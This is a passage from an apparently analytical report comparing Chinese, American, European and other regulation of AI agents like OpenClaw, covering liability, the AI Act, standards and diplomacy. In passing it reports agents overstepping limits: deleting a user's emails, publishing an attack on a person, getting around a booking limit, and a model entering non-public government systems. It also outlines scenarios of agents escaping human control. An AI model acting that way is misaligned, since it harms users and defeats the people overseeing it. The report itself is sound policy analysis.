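On the competing view, the texts make the system look looser than it is, because officials have broad powers and don't have to announce in advance how they will use them. Bank employees lost access to OpenClaw through unpublished notices, and Meta lost Manus after agreeing to buy it. Chinese internet companies remember the earlier campaign against Alibaba and other platforms that the Communist Party thought had grown too powerful. Companies that remember it might treat voluntary guidance as an order, or remove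 a harmless AI tutor in case an inspector mistakes it for an AI companion.

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance put more people and money into office agents after May, though, so fear of the state was probably not holding back agents in general. Official discretion seems to have the most effect where an agent involves something the government already guards closely: state data, emotional influence over the young, or foreign control of technology. Retirees' use of personal agents involved none of these.

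The light treatment of consumer agents could still change quickly. The State Council's legislative plan for 2026 calls for faster work on AI laws, and the Opinions already contain principles that officials could turn into duties. An obvious candidate is the principle that users have the final say, but to enforce it, lawmakers would first have to decide which actions an agent may take without asking.

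## How American and European authorities responded

When OpenClaw appeared, the EU had a general AI law, the AI Act of 2024, but no rules written for agents. Steptoe's *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law* describes several overlapping laws that apply to agents. The United States relied on existing law, state rules and court cases, and the UK mainly published security advice. Through the spring of 2026, most of what Western authorities issued about agents was advice, as in China.

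### Warnings and security advice

One of the earlier warnings came from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP). On 12 February, nearly four weeks before CNCERT's alert in China, it warned of major security risks in agents such as OpenClaw and told people not to use them on systems that hold private or confidential data. A junior minister for economic affairs repeated this advice to the Dutch parliament in April (Aerdts, 2026). The advice has the same drawback as the Chinese guidelines, since anyone who follows it can't connect a mailbox.

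Members of parliament had also asked Aerdts whether AI systems should buy things and enter into contracts on people's behalf. Aerdts answered that it depends on the setting and on whether it is clear who is responsible for the agent's actions. Aerdts also listed unclear responsibility among the main risks of agents.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on AI agents on 17 February (Werner, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Promote Secure, Interoperable Autonomous Systems*). The initiative encourages industry to write standards that would let agents act securely for their users and work with one another. NIST's role is to hold technical meetings and look for gaps in existing standards. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* gives another aim, "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", so the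 initiative combines promotion with safety, much as China's Implementation Opinions do. It places no duties on anyone who makes or sells an agent.

On 1 May six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance called *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (CISA, 2026). They advised organisations to introduce agents gradually, use them only for low-risk tasks, strictly limit their privileges and monitor them continuously. TechInformed reports that they also warned against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data.

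This guidance is close to what CNCERT recommended, but it is meant for different readers. ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian agency, says it is for government, critical infrastructure and industry. A retired person with a laptop can't monitor an agent continuously the way an IT department can. The Chinese ministry's "six dos and six don'ts" at least had a part about personal assistants.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped write the joint guidance and published its own summary. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* highlights the NCSC's point that problems are harder to spot when an agent acts faster than people can review. On 4 August the NCSC called for stronger safeguards after advanced AI models took unauthorised actions during tests on the open internet, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour*.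 On 20 August it published interim advice, again for organisations, on sandboxes, human oversight and tight control of access. Formal guidance was still to come, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

The UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published guidance in May on cyber attacks that use AI (listed in Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security*, 2026). The guidance deals with criminals who use AI against a company, which is a different problem from a person's own agent leaking their email.

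### American consumer law and state law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in any industry. It could, for example, pursue a company that advertised an agent as safe while knowing it leaked passwords. In July the FTC published a draft policy statement on manipulating the output of AI systems, according to the law firm Merits & Tree. If the final version covers sellers who plant text to steer an agent's purchases, it would address one kind of prompt injection. The FTC's powers are much less useful against a free program with no seller and few advertising claims, especially one whose maintainers publicly warn beginners not to use it.

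State law fills some of the gap. Illinois's governor signed an AI safety act in July, and every state has its own rules on contracts and negligence. The lawyer Sarah Zhao points out in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the United States has no national standard of liability for AI, so courts apply each state's law to individual disputes. In March, a California jury found Meta liable for harm to a young user because it had designed Instagram negligently. Someone suing the maker of a packaged agent could try a similar argument, but fault may be harder to assign because OpenClaw has hundreds of contributors, while Instagram is one company's product.

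A federal law aimed only at the most capable AI models would probably not cover OpenClaw, because the framework contains no model, though it could affect which models users can choose. A rule that made model developers liable for unintended harm to third parties would also leave gaps. If an OpenClaw agent cancelled a stranger's gym booking, the stranger might have a claim against the company that developed the agent's model. But the agent's owner may not count as a third party, and the rule would not apply to the people who wrote OpenClaw, because they didn't develop the model.

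### How the AI Act applies to OpenClaw

The AI Act doesn't define agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model cover them. The Commission calls these views "only preliminary". Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the definition of an AI system may not capture what agents do autonomously, according to *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) argues that the law has critical gaps in how it deals with misuse, privacy and oversight.

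*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent uses another company's model, the law applies separately to the model and to the agent built on it, and different companies may be responsible for each. If someone runs OpenClaw on Claude, Anthropic has the duties for the model, but it is harder to say who has the duties for the agent.

In July the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which cover Article 50 of the AI Act. The guidelines explain that the Act exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, do something it prohibits, or fall under Article 50. An agent that emails people falls under Article 50, even if it is open-source. Free components, such as software and tools for building an AI system, are exempt from Article 50 if they aren't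 AI systems themselves.

OpenClaw doesn't fit neatly into either group. The project could argue that it publishes a component, because OpenClaw can't do anything until the user adds a model. A regulator could reply that the project distributes it as a personal agent and that the installer helps the user connect a model within minutes. If the project won, the user might count as the person who turned the component into a system. The Act exempts people who use a system for purely personal purposes from the duties of a "deployer", its word for a user, but not from those of a "provider", who develops a system and puts it into service. Its wording leaves room to argue that a retiree who pasted in an API key is a provider, though that would be absurd and no authority seems to have proposed it.

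The rules are simpler for packaged agents. A company that offers one in the EU under its own name is the provider, whether or not it charges. Under changes made in July, the EU's AI Office alone supervises most agents whose maker also developed the model, which would include OpenAI's Dots. National authorities supervise most of the others.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August. According to the Commission, agents that make bookings, handle correspondence or buy things must tell the people they deal with that they are AI and whom they are acting for. If OpenClaw counts as a system, the agent in the iPad errand would have to tell the brother that it was writing on the user's behalf, unless this was obvious. The Commission interprets that exception narrowly, requiring that there be "almost no doubt left" for an average person, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency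 guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Tech Policy Press describes a case from February in which an OpenClaw agent wrote and published an attack on someone after a software project rejected its contribution. Under the disclosure rule, readers would at least have known that the author was an AI and who had deployed it. The rule does much less for the owner of an agent. It doesn't require the agent to ask before deleting a file, and it gives the owner no compensation afterwards.

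The EU postponed other duties in July through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives the main dates:

- Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and education, have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.
- AI that serves as a safety component in products such as toys and medical devices has until 2 August 2028, a year later than before.
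- Generative systems already on sale before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output in a form that machines can detect.

The first two delays hardly affect a household agent, because tidying an inbox isn't a high-risk use. They would matter if a small business used OpenClaw to rank job applicants. The Act would then require risk management and human oversight, but not until the end of 2027. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't meet those requirements if its behaviour changes over time in ways nobody can trace.

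### Who controls which part

Responsibility for a free framework is hard to assign because no single person or company controls the whole agent. The positions below are likely under the AI Act, but no court has tested them.

| Who | What they control | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's developers | The Gateway, the tools and the default settings | Disclosure duties if OpenClaw is a complete system, but not if it is a free component |
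| Model company | The model's choice of each next step | Duties for general-purpose models, in force since August 2025 |
| Cloud host or installer | The setup, and sometimes the updates | Provider if it offers the agent under its own name, otherwise unclear |
| Skill's writer | The instructions and scripts for a task | Probably exempt from Article 50 if the skill is a free component |
| User | The accounts, permissions and approvals | Exempt from a deployer's duties if the use is purely personal |

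The deletion of Summer Yue's emails shows how responsibility for an open agent's mistakes can be divided. OpenClaw's summary left out her instruction to wait, the model deleted emails, and Yue had connected the mailbox. OpenClaw's developers could blame the model, the model company could blame the missing instruction, and both could say that she gave the agent too much access. With a packaged agent, one company would have been responsible for everything except her own choices.

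When a skill causes harm, the person who wrote it is also involved, and may be anonymous and live in another country. Even an honest writer can't predict everything an agent will do with the skill. Open-source licences usually disclaim any warranty, and a user who gets the code for free has no ordinary sales contract to rely on.

The Commission may clear up some of this. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists planned guidance on responsibilities along the AI value chain, the sequence of companies that contribute to a system. But the AI Act mostly sets out what companies must do before and while they offer a system, so an owner who wants to recover a loss usually needs contract or liability law.

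### A retired owner in Shenzhen, Amsterdam and San Francisco

Suppose a retired person pays a local company to install OpenClaw on a laptop and connect it to a mailbox and a shopping account. The company leaves the sandbox off and doesn't explain the risks. A week later, the owner asks the agent to tidy up the laptop. Without any attacker involved, the agent deletes a folder of family photographs, then reads a discount email and orders an iPad.

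In all three cities, the installer is probably the best company to pursue, because the owner has a contract with it and knows where to find it. The owner could argue that a competent installer would have made a backup and set the agent to ask before buying anything. The company could reply that it promised only to get the program running. The owner would have to prove what the company had agreed to do, how much the loss was worth, and that better work would have prevented it.

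OpenClaw's logs would be the most important evidence. They could show what the owner asked for, what the model requested and whether anyone approved the deletion. If the owner clicked "allow" without reading, the case would be much weaker. The logs are on the laptop that held the deleted photographs, so the owner should copy them before anyone repairs it.

| | Shenzhen | Amsterdam | San Francisco |
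|---|---|---|---|
| Claim beyond the contract | Usually requires proof of the company's fault | Requires proof of fault, or of a defect under the new product liability rules | Usually negligence, under California law |
| Returning the iPad | Usually possible within seven days | Usually possible within 14 days | Depends mainly on the shop's policy |
| Authority that could act | Local market regulator, or the internet regulator over data | Consumer authority, or the AP over personal data | California's attorney general or the FTC |
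| Main unsettled question | Whether the agent's order counts as the owner's | Whether anyone is the provider of a home-assembled agent | Whether an agent's mistake counts as a product defect |

**Shenzhen.** Zhao explains that the Supreme People's Court chose ordinary fault liability as the default because stricter liability might discourage innovation while the industry is young. So unless the claim is based on a contract, the owner has to prove that the model company was at fault, which would be difficult without access to the model.

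Who placed the iPad order is a separate question. The Hangzhou Internet Court has considered a related case, reported in January by Zhejiang's legal newspaper. A chatbot gave a user named Liang wrong information about a university campus and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information was wrong. Liang sued the chatbot's company for 9,999 yuan. The court held that an AI has no legal personality and can't express a binding intention, either for itself or as someone's legal agent, and that the promise didn't count as the company's own.

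By that reasoning, the iPad order would be either the owner's act, carried out with a tool, or no valid order at all. Liang's case doesn't settle which, because it concerned a chatbot's promise, not a purchase through a customer's account. Bamboo Works treats responsibility for an agent's purchases as an open question in China, with the developer, the platform, the device maker and the user all candidates. In practice, the owner would do better to return the iPad, since Chinese consumer law lets people send back most online purchases within seven days without giving a reason.

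**Amsterdam.** EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, so the owner again has a simple remedy, which is to return the iPad. The loss of the photographs could fall under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers the destruction of personal data files. The owner would have to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

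The directive applies only to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, so it would not help someone whose agent dates from the spring. It also excludes free and open-source software that people supply outside a commercial activity. This exclusion probably protects volunteers who contribute to OpenClaw, but perhaps not an installer that sells a ready-made package based on their code. The AP could investigate a company that exposed the owner's personal data, but it might not act over the deletion alone, and it couldn't make the installer pay for the photographs.

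In San Francisco, the owner could sue the installer in small claims court for breach of contract or negligence. A case against the model company would be harder and more expensive, and its terms of service might limit what it owes. The FTC and the state's attorney general can act against deceptive sellers, but they usually look for a pattern of complaints and are unlikely to act over one lost folder.

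The purchase is also harder to undo in California. Neither federal nor state law gives people a general right to return things they bought online just because they changed their mind. Under California's Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, software can form a contract for its user even if nobody reviewed what it did. Legislators passed the act in 1999, when such software followed fixed rules. A shop could cite the act to defend the sale, and the agent's owner could reply that the agent had no permission to buy anything. Courts have had little chance to decide how far the act applies to a program that misunderstands its instructions.

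### Did China regulate agents while the West did not?

The claim fits the United States fairly well and the EU poorly. China did more to address agents specifically, but the EU has stronger binding rules.

China was faster to produce a national policy, but not clearly faster to warn people, since the AP acted nearly four weeks before CNCERT. China's Implementation Opinions came out on 8 May, less than six months after Steinberger published his first version. The EU's main duties for agents came from a law passed in 2024 and took effect only in August. In April, Aerdts was still promising to follow developments and work with other European governments.

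The Opinions and Framework 3.0 carry no penalties of their own. China's binding July rules exclude ordinary work assistants and cap fines at about $30,000. Article 50 applies to agents that deal with people, and breaches can bring fines hundreds of times higher. However, Chinese authorities can also order a company to stop a service, and the notices to banks and state agencies were binding on their staff. The joint guidance from the American, British and allied agencies was only advice, even for government departments.

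Neither side offers much protection to the owner of a personal agent. China's advice was better suited to beginners, and the Opinions state that users should have the final say. The EU gives people more usable rights, such as the right to return the iPad or, for newer products, to sue over a defect without proving fault. But these rights come from general consumer law and aren't specific to agents. An American's protection depends more on the state, the shop and the contract.

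China has reported more enforcement than the EU, but its figures are hard to interpret. Merits & Tree reports that the first stage of a CAC campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information. Shanghai's regulator had given almost the same figure in June for agents in the city, so the two totals may overlap or describe the same cases. Neither is evidence of action against agents that lose people's files. EU authorities got most of their enforcement powers on 2 August (European Commission, 2026), and there seem to be no publicised fines over a personal agent so far.

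## Whether agent-safety norms will be shared or separate

Chinese, American and European authorities gave people similar advice about agents in 2026: limit what the agent can reach, keep it away from sensitive data and watch what it does. That could be the start of shared norms, meaning expectations that people in all these places follow in practice. Norms for agents come in four kinds:

- Technical standards are written specifications, such as the message format in which an agent calls a tool.
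- Company practice is what developers build in by choice, such as a pause before the agent spends money.
- Laws are binding rules with penalties behind them.
- Commitments between states are promises that governments make to each other, for example to report serious incidents.

Adoption affects some kinds of norms more than others. It affects technical standards most directly, because a programmer who writes a connector for a shop wants it to work with as many agents as possible. It also affects company practice, since many complaints about deleted files give a company good reason to add an undo button. Lawmakers may act before there is anything to adopt, as the EU did when it passed the AI Act more than a year before OpenClaw existed. Governments can also promise each other to keep humans in charge of weapons whether or not people use OpenClaw.

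### More users, more influence?

The country where people use agents most could set the standards for everyone. CFR sees signs that industry norms are "starting to flow the other direction across the Pacific", and price is the main reason to take this seriously. CFR cites estimates that Chinese models can cost between a twentieth and a fifth as much as American ones. A developer in Indonesia who picks a cheap Chinese model for an agent also gets its formats, documentation and default settings. If enough developers do this, other companies will have to support the same formats.

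Heavy use also exposes faults early. After the spring craze, Chinese industry groups wrote security guidance for finance and manufacturing. Their delegates could present this guidance to international committees as tested practice.

OpenClaw's history is evidence against this view. China had more exposed instances than the United States from February to July, yet a small group of maintainers led by an OpenAI employee kept deciding the program's defaults. One of their updates broke Tencent's WeChat connector. Tencent later gained some influence by paying for maintainers, but it had to work within the project's procedures.

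CFR also doubts that wide use automatically brings the power to set global standards. It thinks the United States could lead on trusted frameworks even if China dominates markets where price matters most. It wants Washington to take three steps, none of which requires more Americans to run agents: support evaluation standards led by NIST, encourage open-source models with independent checks, and reassert itself at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that sets telecoms standards.

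The EU has few large agent companies, but it also has influence, because any company that wants European customers must follow its disclosure rule. That influence comes from controlling access to a rich market, which a country can do even if its citizens are slow to adopt agents.

### Separate platforms, separate norms

A second view is that the Chinese and Western systems have too little in common to share norms. An agent in China typically works through WeChat or Feishu and uses a Chinese model, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models there. An American's agent might log in to Gmail and pay through ChatGPT Wallet. Both may ask for approval before a purchase, but different companies design the approval screen, hold the records and verify the user's identity.

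Both governments are widening the gap. China's Implementation Opinions encourage developers to make agents compatible with open-source chips, operating systems and models, which Geopolitechs sees as part of a long effort to avoid depending on foreign technology. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in mid-November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Geopolitechs warns that completely incompatible agent systems could split the AI world much as the internet has splintered.

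But the Chinese agencies also want companies to sell agents abroad, and the Opinions call for helping them comply with foreign laws and adapt to local culture. A Chinese company with customers in Germany would have to satisfy both countries' rules. If one country requires approval for payments over €100 and the other for all payments, the company can comply with both by having the agent ask every time. It would need two products if one country required agents to avoid a political subject and the other protected the user's right to read about it. Most safety controls are like the payment rule, where following the stricter version satisfies both countries, so separate platforms could still end up with similar controls.

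### The same code fails in the same way

The best argument for shared norms is that the technical problems are the same everywhere. Pirch and colleagues compare an agent to a computer's operating system, which has to run programs without letting them damage each other. The model corresponds to an untrusted user, its tools to the controlled functions through which programs reach the disk or network, and the software around the model to the kernel, the core that controls what programs can do.

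All four agents tested lacked some basic protections that operating systems have. They mixed trusted and untrusted text, and they enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that handles incoming messages, so an attacker who takes over that code may be able to bypass the permissions. One of the four, Nanobot, comes from a laboratory at the University of Hong Kong, and another, NemoClaw, from Nvidia in California, so these faults weren't limited to one country's engineers.

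The remedies are decades old. They include isolating each task, separating the part that reads messages from the part that grants access, and giving every program only the privileges it needs. They work the same way in any country, which probably explains why Chinese and Western authorities gave such similar advice without apparent coordination.

Companies may know the remedy and still not use it, though. Pirch and colleagues found that running these agents securely took detailed knowledge and careful configuration, and they consider some of the agents' abilities insecure by design. Companies everywhere also have a commercial reason to interrupt users less often. Shared failures may therefore lead to the same recommended controls, but companies and regulators may apply them with very different strictness.

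### The controls one by one

Singapore is useful to this comparison because companies from both China and the United States do business there. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, about a week before OpenClaw got its present name. The framework is voluntary and is written for organisations that deploy agents, not for individuals who run them at home. It asks organisations to assess and limit the risks in advance, make particular people accountable, put technical controls in place throughout the agent's life, and help users act responsibly.

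The American column below combines the cybersecurity agencies' advice with work by NIST. In February, NIST's cybersecurity centre proposed a project on identifying agents and authorising their actions.

| Control | China's Implementation Opinions | US standards work and advice | EU law | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Agents must stay within what the user authorised | Give agents as few privileges as possible | Security and risk management for high-risk systems | Limit tools, data and autonomy before deployment |
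| Human confirmation | Three classes of decision, with the final say for the user | Start with low-risk tasks and keep people in oversight | Human oversight of high-risk systems | Human approval at important checkpoints, such as irreversible actions |
| Logs | Explore verifiable records for key uses | Monitor agents continuously | Automatic logs for high-risk systems | Monitor and log after deployment |
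| Vetting of skills | Manage extension tools and explore shared warnings | General advice on software suppliers | General security law for commercial software | Restrict agents to approved tools and services |
| Identity and registration | Explore a registration platform with digital identities | Adapt existing login standards, with no public register | Disclosure to people, and a database of high-risk systems | Tie each agent's identity to someone accountable |
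| Recall | Recalls in sensitive sectors | No recall power specific to agents | Authorities can order the withdrawal or recall of AI systems | Be ready to take a faulty agent offline |

The entries on permissions and confirmation agree most closely. A company could design one approval system that fits all four columns, for example one that lets the agent read freely, requires confirmation before it sends or buys anything, and blocks it from changing its own permissions. But only the EU column consists mainly of binding law, and its strictest duties do not apply yet.

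Vetting of skills is the weakest area in the table, even though malicious skills were among the first problems researchers documented. Nobody listed clearly requires a marketplace to verify who wrote a skill. This may be because a skill can be a page of ordinary instructions, which doesn't fit easily into rules written for software.

Packaged agents are easier to recall than open ones. Tencent can switch off QClaw for all users at once, but nobody can remove OpenClaw from people's laptops. The nearest equivalent is for a marketplace to withdraw a bad skill, a cloud company to stop its customers' instances, or a model company to refuse the agent's requests.

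### Same words, different purposes

China and Western countries can both call for traceability but disagree about its purpose. If an agent deletes a folder of photographs, a good log helps the agent's owner find out why. The same log can contain everything the owner asked the agent to read, write and buy, which also makes it useful to a government that wants to monitor people.

The Implementation Opinions contain both purposes. They present traceable records as a way to prevent major harm from an agent's improper conduct. But the preceding points also require agents to follow "mainstream societal values", and the agencies want to promote uses that include guiding public opinion. An agent that helped its user share a banned article would be misbehaving by that standard, even if it did exactly what the user wanted.

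Western governments can also obtain logs. European regulators can demand them from the makers of high-risk systems, and American police can get a warrant. China and the West differ in what officials may look for and how easily the owner can challenge them in an independent court. OpenClaw keeps its logs on the user's own machine, which is enough to work out what went wrong. A shared ledger like the one the Chinese agencies want to explore would make records harder to falsify, but it could also put them beyond the owner's control.

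Reports of software flaws raise the same difficulty. Since 2021 Chinese companies have had to tell the MIIT about flaws in their products within 48 hours. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting flaws that attackers are already using. Both rules can get software repaired sooner. But Microsoft suggested in 2022 that hackers linked to the Chinese state were probably benefiting from the Chinese reports, and people who believe that will hesitate to send details of a serious OpenClaw flaw to Beijing. A common reporting form wouldn't solve this, because they distrust the recipient.

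### The contest over how agents connect

Companies from both countries already work together on technical standards. Without a shared protocol, every agent needs its own connector for every service, so ten agents and 1,000 services would need 10,000 connectors. A shared protocol reduces that to 1,010, because each agent and each service needs only one.

The best-known protocol for connecting agents to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024. A service that supports MCP gives the agent a list of its tools and the information each one needs. The agent sends a request in the agreed format, and the service returns the result. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation, which hosts many large open-source projects.

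Geopolitechs reports that this body is open to Chinese participation and that Huawei has joined as a Gold Member, alongside Lenovo. The body plans to work with the W3C and the IETF, which set many of the web's and internet's basic standards. Gold is a paid tier below the top one, and each project's maintainers make the technical decisions, so Huawei's membership doesn't let it rewrite MCP. It does give Huawei's engineers a place to object, propose changes and learn early what is planned.

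China is also promoting its own agent interoperability protocol, AIP. In the Implementation Opinions, the three agencies call for wider use of national and industry standards for AIP and for exploring platforms where agents could register. These platforms would give each agent a digital identity, list its abilities, help other agents find it and hold information about its developer, protocols and compliance certificates. Geopolitechs compares this to planning a future internet on which agents deal directly with each other.

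Supporting two protocols would take more work than supporting one, though perhaps not enough to force a merger. In the example above, if all 1,000 services supported both protocols and each agent supported one, the total would be 2,010 connectors, about twice as many as with a single protocol and a fifth as many as with none. Large companies could easily afford to support both, and programmers could also write software that translates between them.

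Establishing trust between agent systems is harder than translating their messages. Suppose someone in Shenzhen uses an agent to order tulip bulbs from a shop in Amsterdam. The shop's software can convert the message from AIP to MCP, but the shop still has to know whom the agent represents and whether that person has authorised the purchase. An agent usually proves this with a digital token from an organisation the shop trusts. If the token comes from a Chinese registry the shop doesn't recognise, a perfect translation of the order won't help. A Dutch agent without a Chinese registration would have the same problem booking a hotel in Hangzhou.

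Whether the norms are shared depends largely on whether registration stays optional. Someone running OpenClaw at home could ignore a voluntary registry until the large platforms began to refuse unregistered agents. Registration would then work like a licence, even without a law. The agencies have only promised to explore a registry. One that accepted foreign identities might connect the two systems better than having none.

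Chinese companies are also working on common rules at home. On 4 November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, launched a "self-discipline convention" on agents, led by a research institute under the MIIT. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight measures, including trust mechanisms, shared infrastructure for connecting agents, security defences and user protection. The founders agreed to let industry associations and the public oversee their work. The convention could make Chinese agents more consistent with each other, even if it doesn't bring them closer to Western ones. Huawei is involved in both this effort and the Linux Foundation's, so it, at least, expects to need both.

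### Loss of control or a spending limit?

American and Chinese experts reportedly worry about different things. According to Geopolitechs, many US experts fear that agents could escape human control by getting around limits on their resources, trading online or betting on prediction markets, and acquiring more resources through grey markets. Many Chinese experts reply that these scenarios assume agents have unlimited resources and permissions, when in practice people can limit both and shut the agents down. Geopolitechs cites no survey of either group, so this comparison is a knowledgeable observer's impression.

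The Chinese argument is quite strong for a household agent. An agent with 500 yuan on a prepaid card can't spend 600, however cleverly it reasons, because the card company enforces the limit. A cap on tokens works the same way. These controls are cheap, and people can use them without understanding how the model reasons.

They also leave a lot uncovered. An agent with full access to a mailbox can delete every message without exceeding its permissions. Limits also depend on the software that enforces them, and the OpenClaw agent in the gym test usually got around the booking limit. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) mentions a more serious case, in which an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise in June. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone's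 individual records had been accessed, but the exercise was presumably not meant to reach an outside government's website.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, takes the American worry seriously. In a letter of 29 November to the prime minister, its leaders wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). A Chinese sceptic could answer that this is a reason to rely on outer limits, which don't depend on the model's intentions. The American reply would be that a model good enough at finding software flaws will eventually find one in the limits.

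So the disagreement is partly about how well limits hold as models improve, which both countries could investigate. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, has suggested technical exchanges on a very similar question. At a Brookings Institution event in October, covered by China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Sheehan asked how to build sandboxes that actually constrain models, and how to test systems that behave differently when they recognise a test.

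In each country, some experts hold a different view from the one Geopolitechs attributes to most of them. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, joined Geoffrey Hinton and others in a July 2025 statement from Shanghai that warned of AI escaping human control. TC260's latest safety framework contains a similar warning. In the United States, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, that ordinary security measures such as restricted privileges can do much to keep AI under control, which is close to the view Geopolitechs calls Chinese.

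The two presidents also reverse the pattern. At their September summit, Xi Jinping said AI must develop under human control, while Donald Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). The dispute hardly matters to someone choosing settings for a personal agent, because both groups would start by restricting the agent's access. It matters more to governments deciding whether to slow down or inspect the companies that build the strongest models.

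### What governments have promised each other

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. At the first meeting, in Beijing in May, they agreed to talk about AI safety protocols, according to To Vima. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* points out that neither government's official account explicitly mentioned their intensifying competition over technology.

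At the Washington summit in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The governments' statements, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

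The channel's purpose is unclear. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. By mid-November, EconoTimes could still find no public information about who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

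An agent incident could easily cause such a mistake. Suppose a malicious skill spread through thousands of OpenClaw instances on rented Chinese servers, and those instances began attacking American websites. A quick alert that the skill was a criminal's and was being removed would be valuable. But the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has described the channel as a way for each government to report incidents involving its own models. OpenClaw has no model of its own, and these instances might be running models from several countries, so it is unclear whether either government would think it should send the alert.

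Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command" (quoted in ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). China's public summary of the dialogue didn't list these subjects, according to EconoTimes.

After the meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in any military decision that uses AI. This extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The agreement also has no direct bearing on civilian agents, since "human control" here means that an officer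 approves a major strike, while in the Implementation Opinions it means that a user can overrule an assistant.

Britain wants something broader. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, which the UK will chair in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
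- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail is close to China's principle that users have the final say, so Chinese officials could probably sign it without any product having to change. The third would be harder for them to accept, and perhaps for the Americans, because someone has to decide which foreign experts may examine a company's systems. The Compact mainly covers developers of the most advanced models. It doesn't address who should report an incident when a volunteer wrote the framework, a stranger wrote the skill and a retiree ran the agent.

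Its prospects are uncertain. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Politico report of early December, lists several obstacles, including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Trump and Xi also plan to hold their fourth meeting of the year there.

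Smaller steps may be more realistic. At the Brookings event, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a model for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more promising. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", starting with limited information about incidents, including those already public. Accidents with open agent frameworks would suit this well because anyone can read the code, people in both countries run it, and reports of accidents such as a deleted mailbox don't reveal military secrets.

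### How to tell whether norms are converging

Joint statements will be poor evidence, since governments can agree on "human control" and mean different things by it. The following would be more convincing, and outsiders could check all of them:

The Implementation Opinions promote mutual recognition of test results and certificates, but don't specify whether that includes foreign ones. Testing norms will be shared if a regulator or large buyer in Europe accepts a Chinese laboratory's security test of an agent without repeating it, or the reverse. Singapore might do this first, since it already has agreements with Finland, Germany and South Korea to recognise each other's cybersecurity labels for smart devices.

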